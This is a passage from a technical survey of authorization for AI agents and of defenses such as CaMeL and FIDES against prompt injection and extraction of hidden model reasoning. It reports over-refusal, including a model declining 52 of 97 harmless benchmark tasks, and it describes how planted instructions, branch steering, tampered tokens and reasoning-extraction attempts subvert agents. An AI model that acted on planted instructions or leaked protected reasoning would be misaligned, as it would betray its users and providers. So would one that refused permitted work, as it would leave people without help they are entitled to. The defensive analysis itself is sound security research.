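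| 14:06 | Read the inbox | Yes | No, because the token is only for the calendar | Refused |
| 14:12 | Read Thursday's appointments, with the time limit deleted from the token | No | Not checked | Refused |

In the last request, the service computes s₂ from the two remaining caveats, but the agent sent s₃. If the agent had kept the time limit, the tag would have matched and the service would have refused the request for arriving too late. None of these decisions depends on how well the weaker model follows instructions.

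The calendar service still can't identify who used the token. Anybody who copied it before 14:10 could have read the calendar too. A fourth caveat could tie the token to the scheduling agent's key, and a fifth could record the agent's name for the service's log. The caveats also don't control what the scheduling agent does with the appointments after reading them.

Token exchange could produce much the same result. The new token would have the calendar as its audience, a read-only scope and an expiry time of 14:10, with the user as subject and the scheduling agent as actor. The calendar service could then record the agent's name in its log. But the orchestrator would have to contact the authorization server, and would get these limits only if that server offered a read-only scope and issued ten-minute tokens.

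OAuth and macaroons can be combined. According to a presentation by Madden (2024), a macaroon can use OAuth's standard fields as caveats, including scope, audience, expiry and the key the holder must have. If an authorization server checks the token, it reports the earliest expiry time among the caveats. Madden also lists reasons not to use macaroons, chiefly that they have no standard and that few people like the library most developers use.

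### Proposals for AI agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that tells an application who has logged in. It uses separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them, so a service can check who authorized the agent as well as what it may do. South and colleagues also suggest that a user could set a policy in one place for all their agents, which would be much easier than configuring each one.

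*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., 2026) proposes "Delegation Capability Tokens" based on macaroons or on Biscuits, a similar format. In the paper's example, a token lets an agent use a Google Drive server, but only to read the files in one project's folder. Each agent in a long chain could add further restrictions before passing the token on. The paper presents these tokens as an illustration of what agent protocols could include, not as a finished design.

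A service needs the root key to check a macaroon, and anyone with that key can also issue new ones. *AIP* therefore describes macaroons as suitable when a token stays within one organization's systems and every service that checks it is trusted. Biscuits avoid this problem by using public-key signatures, which let a service check a token without being able to create one. They are therefore a better fit when an orchestrator at one company delegates to an agent at another.

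*CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons among cooperating agents. In its example, an orchestrator restricts its macaroon to a "Projects" area before giving it to a manager agent. *CAPMAS* also uses a trained model to infer which permissions a task needs from the wording of the request. This would save developers from writing a rule for every task, but the macaroon enforces the model's choices even when they are wrong.

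*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) has stricter rules for delegation chains. A service must check every step, and no agent may give another agent more permission than it has itself. The paper also recommends time limits and allows policies to cap the length of a chain.

### What the IETF and NIST have done

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, has advanced furthest at the IETF. It mostly combines existing standards. According to the IETF's record for the draft, the working group on workload identity has adopted it and continues the work under a new name. A *workload* is a running program that needs its own identity. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, but does not make it a standard.

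The draft puts the user in a token's subject field and the agent in its client field, and requires services to consider both. It recommends credentials that expire quickly and describes fixed API keys as unsuitable for agents. For work inside a single service, it recommends *transaction tokens*, which are valid for one transaction with particular details, so a token for a $50 payment would not work for a $500 one.

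Several individual drafts cover narrower questions. IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) adds a field for the type of actor. Cruz's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (2026) proposes fields for an agent's task, its limits and any human oversight it needs. Kumar (2026) combines token exchange with tokens tied to a key and explicitly leaves model selection to other specifications.

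Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that a platform hosting many agents sign a short statement of identity for each one. Once an administrator has approved the platform, new agents don't need to be registered individually. In the draft's example, each statement is valid for five minutes. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing for it. The proposal covers only agents that act on their own behalf, and other standards would handle delegation from users. Carleton notes that the proposal doesn't describe a shipped design or Anthropic's plans.

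The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST (2026) invited comments until April 2 on which standards companies use, what new problems agents cause, and how to audit agents and limit prompt injection. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's (2026) talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, scheduled for November 10. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, whose aims include research on agent authentication, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS.

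### Which proposals identify the model

Most of these proposals identify the user and the agent, but not the model:

| Proposal | User | Application or agent | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues (token exchange) | Subject | Actor | No dedicated field | Published standard |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Subject | Client | No dedicated field | Adopted by an IETF working group |
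| IETF actor profile | Subject | Actor, with its type | Only the type of actor | Individual draft |
| Carleton | Outside its scope | Each agent separately | No dedicated field | Exploratory individual draft |
| *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | The person who delegates | Each agent in the chain | A field for the agent's model | Research proposal |

Kasselman and colleagues treat the model as an outside service that the agent calls, much like a tool. An agent therefore keeps its identity and tokens when it switches models. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2 halfway through a task and Opus 5 takes over, the calendar service receives the same token as before and cannot detect the switch.

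A field for the model doesn't fully solve this, because the agent's developer could fill it in wrongly or forget to update it. Only the model's provider knows for certain which model produced an output, and the provider normally isn't involved in the request to the calendar service. Anthropic's reasoning blocks do record which model wrote them, but other companies can't check that record without Anthropic's key. A reliable field would need a signed statement from the provider identifying the model that produced the specific output behind the request.

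It is debatable how much a calendar service needs the model's identity. The orchestrator can stop a weaker model from deleting appointments by giving it a read-only token, and the service can enforce that limit without identifying the model. The model's identity matters more for investigating an incident or for restricting a dangerous operation to certain models. For most delegated tasks, giving each agent a narrow token would probably help more than adding a field that identifies the model, and developers can already issue such tokens.

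The tools for doing so are at different stages of use. OAuth is the most widely deployed authorization framework, according to *AIP*. MCP requires audience checks on servers that use its authorization rules, but download counts don't show how many servers enforce them. At least one commercial identity product has offered macaroons since 2020, when its vendor described them in Security Boulevard's *Cloud Series*. Methods for tracing a request through several agents to the original user are less mature. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that would let every service along the chain verify the request's path back to that user.

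## Limits on what a model does with content it may read

A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. Binding a reasoning block therefore controls which model the service may use to decode it, but not what that model does with the text afterward. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues warn users never to treat encrypted reasoning as confidential storage.

The provider can train the model not to repeat what it has read, and can filter its answers. Software outside the model can also limit what happens when training and filters fail.

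### Refusal training and output classifiers

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Panfilov and colleagues recommend training models to recognize requests to transcribe hidden reasoning, even when the rest of the request looks innocent. They list this as future work.

An output classifier checks the model's finished answer. A simple one could compare the answer with the hidden reasoning and block long identical passages, but it would catch loose paraphrases less reliably. Anthropic lists improved distillation classifiers among its existing defenses, but doesn't say how often they succeed.

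Combining the two defenses helps because an attempt has to get past both. At the 0.2% success rate OpenAI measured for GPT-6.2 Astra, someone who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. If an additional classifier missed one leak in ten, the success rate would fall to 0.02% and the chance to about 10%. This assumes the two defenses fail independently, which is optimistic, because a request unusual enough to get past the training may also produce an answer the classifier doesn't recognize. However, 500 suspicious requests give the provider many opportunities to notice and ban the account.

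When a model's own training is its only protection against prompt injection, how well it resists varies by model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models against 949 attack cases each, and the success rate of the attacks ranged from 0% to 36.1%. The researchers warn that the 0% may reflect the attacks in their benchmark, because attackers who adapted their methods in a larger test had some success against every frontier model it covered.

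A cautious model may also refuse harmless tasks. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 such tasks when no attack was present, possibly because they came from a well-known security benchmark.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is built on the assumption that attackers will sometimes fool a model. It extends the "dual LLM" pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

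1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never reads the emails, web pages or files that the plan will use.
2. An *interpreter*, an ordinary program with no language model inside it, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a date.
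4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy examines the tags on the call's values and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities. Unlike the capabilities in Hardy's solution, they describe a piece of data and don't by themselves give anyone access to an object.

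Suppose an agent can read a workplace chat and send direct messages. Its policy says that a recipient's address must come from a trusted source. The refused call below follows an example by Nikolaou and colleagues:

| User's request | Source of the address | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to bob@example.com | The user | Allowed |
| Find Bob's address in the general channel and send "Meeting at 3pm" to it | The quarantined model, which took it from the channel's messages | Refused |

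If somebody in the channel posted a false address for Bob, the quarantined model could return it, but the interpreter wouldn't send anything there. The interpreter would also refuse if the address were correct, because the policy depends only on where the address came from. The tags for permitted readers support a different kind of policy. If the user asked the agent to send Bob a summary of a private channel he hadn't joined, such a policy could block the message even though the user had supplied the address.

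The separation offers some protection even without policies, because untrusted text can't add a step to a plan that the privileged model has already written. But it can change the values the plan uses, and those values can decide which branch of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this *branch steering*. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and finds that a fake cookie notice could lead an agent to a malicious site through a branch meant for closing real notices.

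### How FIDES uses labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people on both lists may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

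FIDES checks two main policies before a tool call:

- *Integrity:* an action with real consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.
- *Confidentiality:* the agent may send data only to recipients who are all on its list of permitted readers.

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time and can read trusted results as it goes. If the planner read an untrusted result, everything it decided afterward would be untrusted too, so FIDES stores that result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

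The planner can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the variable. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The isolated model answers yes or no, and the planner decides what to do next. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details for the calendar tool to use, and the planner never reads them. A malicious email could still cause a wrong answer, but it can't pass an instruction to the planner through a yes or no.

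FIDES stops the agent from sending secret data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but an observer can still infer something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out too many useful actions.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. The benchmark places attackers' instructions in the data that the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance.

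Later reruns of CaMeL confirmed its security but found a much larger loss of task success. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defense, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks only. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without attacks to compare its decisions with those of their own extension, CaMeLoT.

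| System | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, tested by Costa and colleagues | 0 | 50% on average across the four environments | An ordinary agent without policies: 152 successful attacks and 84% of tasks |
| CaMeL, rerun for *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | SecureClaw: 59 of 97 tasks |
| CaMeL, rerun by Garby and colleagues | None in the completed runs | 37.5% | CaMeL without policies: some successful attacks and about twice as many tasks |
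| CaMeL, rerun by Nikolaou and colleagues | Not tested | 49 of 97 | CaMeLoT: 51 of 97 tasks |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the tests used different models and some required changes to CaMeL's code. But in all of them, enforcing policies blocks the benchmark's attacks and also prevents a good deal of ordinary work.

With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent given the same policies as FIDES also stopped every attack, but it completed only 42% of tasks. FIDES raised that to 50%, the gain of 8 percentage points that Costa and colleagues emphasize. FIDES's completion rate was still 34 points below that of an agent without policies, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the loss as modest. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent, but only with policy checks turned off for both.

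Costa and colleagues also had to label AgentDojo's data themselves. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline and covered every place an attack could appear, but a company labeling its own data wouldn't have a list of those places.

The tracking can also have flaws despite a perfect benchmark score. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if a secret condition is false. If the condition is true, the program skips the change, and the old value reveals the secret. CaMeL tags only values that the program changes, so it would treat the old value as public. To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its labels follow every such influence.

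### Why hidden reasoning is a different problem

CaMeL and FIDES protect a user against malicious instructions in data. Their tests did not cover reasoning passed between model tiers, and the designs would need substantial changes to stop a customer from extracting that reasoning.

Both systems treat the user's request as trusted, but in an extraction attempt the user is the attacker. They also mainly check tool calls, which leaves text answers unprotected, as with ScopeGate. FIDES could in principle check answers too, but every answer based on reasoning that the customer is not allowed to read would get the same label as that reasoning. The provider would therefore have to exempt answers from the check, as with the Bell–LaPadula writing rule.

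More precise tracking might help a little. Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies which parts of a model's input influenced its response and ignores the labels on the rest. But an answer usually depends on the reasoning behind it, so the labels on that reasoning would usually still apply.

These designs are better suited to planted reasoning, because it causes harm through tools. A service could label reasoning from another account or a weaker model as untrusted. A planner that read it directly would then lose permission to take consequential actions. The planner could still ask an isolated model narrow questions about the reasoning, but that is much less useful than continuing from it.

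In the closest experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a group of agents that delegate to one another can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each of them. In their example, one agent reads a database that contains a planted instruction. The orchestrator treats the result as untrusted but includes a summary of it in its request to a third agent. That agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so the planted instruction becomes part of its plan.

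The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction whose text depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it moves to the next agent. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

A service that moves work between model tiers could make the same mistake if it presented one model's output to another as a trusted instruction. Multi-CaMeL shows that labels can be preserved in such a handoff. But its agents exchanged visible text rather than encrypted reasoning, and the researchers did not test what happens when a strong model's hidden reasoning reaches a model with weaker safeguards.

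### Policy-writing effort and lost flexibility

In CaMeL, someone has to write a policy function for each tool. Tallam and Miller (2025) argue in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a company with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping the rules in one place, in a language designed for policies, and reusing common ones such as "share only within the company".

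General policies can reduce the work further. Costa and colleagues used three policies for all of AgentDojo, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 CaMeL policies for the same benchmark. But FIDES also needs accurate labels on the data, and someone has to write the code that assigns them, which offsets some of the reduction.

CaMeLoT can derive some rules from the user's request. A language model proposes requirements from a fixed list of types, such as "approval must come before this action". Ordinary code then rejects malformed requirements and translates the rest into logic. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan against these rules before any tool runs, so it can catch problems before the task is underway. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model gets an explanation and can try again. CaMeL's own checks are still needed because some facts, such as who can currently read a file, aren't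 known until the plan runs.

Lost flexibility is the more serious objection. Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in untrusted data, such as reading a bill and paying it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which they consider a valuable trade for security. That trade is reasonable for an agent with a narrow job but less attractive for a general assistant.

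Tallam and Miller propose stricter checks for riskier actions. Reading public data would need only a basic check, a change to the user's own files might need confirmation, and a bank transfer would need full checks and stronger proof of the user's identity. They don't report testing these levels with CaMeL. Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many confirmation requests start approving them without thinking.

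Garby and colleagues let a plan explicitly *endorse* untrusted data, which means trusting it for a particular purpose. The endorsement appears in the plan, so a reviewer can find it afterward. On the banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked both attacks, but it couldn't have paid a genuine bill either.

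Stronger models also seem to lose less performance under the restrictions. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. The researchers turned off CaMeL's policies in these tests, so the figures exclude the part of the design that caused the largest losses on AgentDojo.

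Computer use remains harder because the planner has to prepare for screens it can't see. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Their agent kept at most 57% of frontier models' performance.

A looser policy could recover some of the lost tasks. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to an agent's command line, describes a rule that requires at least one of integrity and confidentiality. Under this rule, a user can deliberately have the agent send a private file to someone who isn't on the file's list of readers. The agent would refuse to send the same file if untrusted data had influenced the decision.
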